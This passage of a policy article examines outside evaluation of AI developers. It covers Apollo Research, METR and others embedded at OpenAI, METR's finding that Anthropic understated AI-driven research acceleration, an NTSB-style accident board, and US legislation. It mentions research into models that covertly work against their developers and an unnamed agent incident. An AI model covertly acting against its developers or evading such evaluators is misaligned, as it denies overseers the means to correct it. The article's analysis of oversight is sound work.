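Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages such behaviour and whether it occurs when OpenAI uses its models internally. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The terms also let Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally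 confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

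In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. These limits matter because the main unanswered questions about the summer are about what people did. An assessor who can read transcripts but not messages might learn what the agents did in May, but not whom the internal team told. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

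The programme is also short compared with what researchers have recommended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. Transluce does have such a route, as it can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee. Apollo Research warns in its September principles that assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to stop a training run or delay a release.

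### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows that a voluntary check can contradict a company's own assessment. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that included an assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR then examined internal data and concluded in November that the report had understated the acceleration. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

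This finding affects every reassessment schedule. If progress has doubled in speed, a risk report becomes as outdated in three months as it previously did in six. Anthropic's policy therefore has a threshold for accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes the acceleration or expects it.

METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic stated, in a securities filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so it didn't concede that current models had already met the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's review influenced the statement, but Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion anyway, and five days is too short a gap to tell which happened.

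Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company argued that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern when the danger is acceleration, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could test the estimate without publishing the details.

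### Comparison with an accident board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) doesn't need an invitation to investigate a civil aviation accident. It also investigates some other transport accidents. Congress funds it, and the president nominates its five members, whom the Senate must confirm. It can inspect wreckage and records, order tests and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents.

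| Check | Access | Independence | Publication | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days; OpenAI set the dates; no use of the main model | No payment, but free computing and reliance on future invitations | Public report; OpenAI could redact non-public information | None |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Selected models, records and staff, for six weeks to four months in the two fullest published terms | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI approves its staff | Public reports with redactions; Transluce can't report on internal-only models | None; Transluce can appeal to a board committee |
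| METR's review of Anthropic | Internal data supplied by Anthropic | Reliance on Anthropic for access | Public report; Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence | None |
| NTSB | Sites, records, equipment and witnesses | Public funding; separate from the regulator and the industry | Public report and supporting documents, with protection for trade secrets | Subpoenas; can't order safety changes |

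The NTSB depends on companies too. It invites manufacturers and airlines to supply engineers for an investigation, because they know the aircraft best, but its own staff lead the work and the board decides on the probable cause. It can't ground an aircraft or rewrite a rule. It can only make recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to any that concern it. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make Boeing reconsider its assumptions about how pilots respond when several alerts go off at once. An independent body had therefore questioned the assumption behind the FAA's crash estimate, but only after the second crash.

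With similar powers, investigators could have asked OpenAI's on-call staff why they let the evaluation continue on 27 June, and read the messages those staff sent at the time. They could have traced the agents' behaviour back to May without asking the company to extend the dates. They could also have published a harsh report without losing access to the next case.

An AI board would have to differ from the NTSB in some ways. Plane crashes are few and obvious, but developers discover many AI incidents in their own records, so the board would depend on companies to report them. It would also need a written threshold for taking a case, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems, or it would have too many minor cases to handle. A full NTSB investigation often takes a year or more. An AI developer may replace its models several times in that period, so the board's early findings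 would matter more than its final report.

Compulsion can also make people less candid. A witness who expects a lawsuit will consult a lawyer before answering, and California is already suing OpenAI over its agents. Federal law reduces this problem in transport by barring NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. An AI board would probably need the same protection, though people harmed by an agent would then have to prove their cases with other evidence.

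### Proposals in Congress

The main US proposals focus more on regular outside verification than on accident investigation. According to Singh, OpenAI has backed a provision for mandatory independent verification in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which became public in October. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but after objections Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

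Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes strong AI legislation more likely, but a bill would still normally need President Trump's signature. The rules for choosing and paying evaluators would matter as much as a duty to hire one. If a company can choose its evaluator, define the questions and pick someone else after a harsh report, making the assessment compulsory won't remove the pressure that METR described. A public body could instead assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a fee on developers, so that no company could punish an unwelcome finding by withholding future work.
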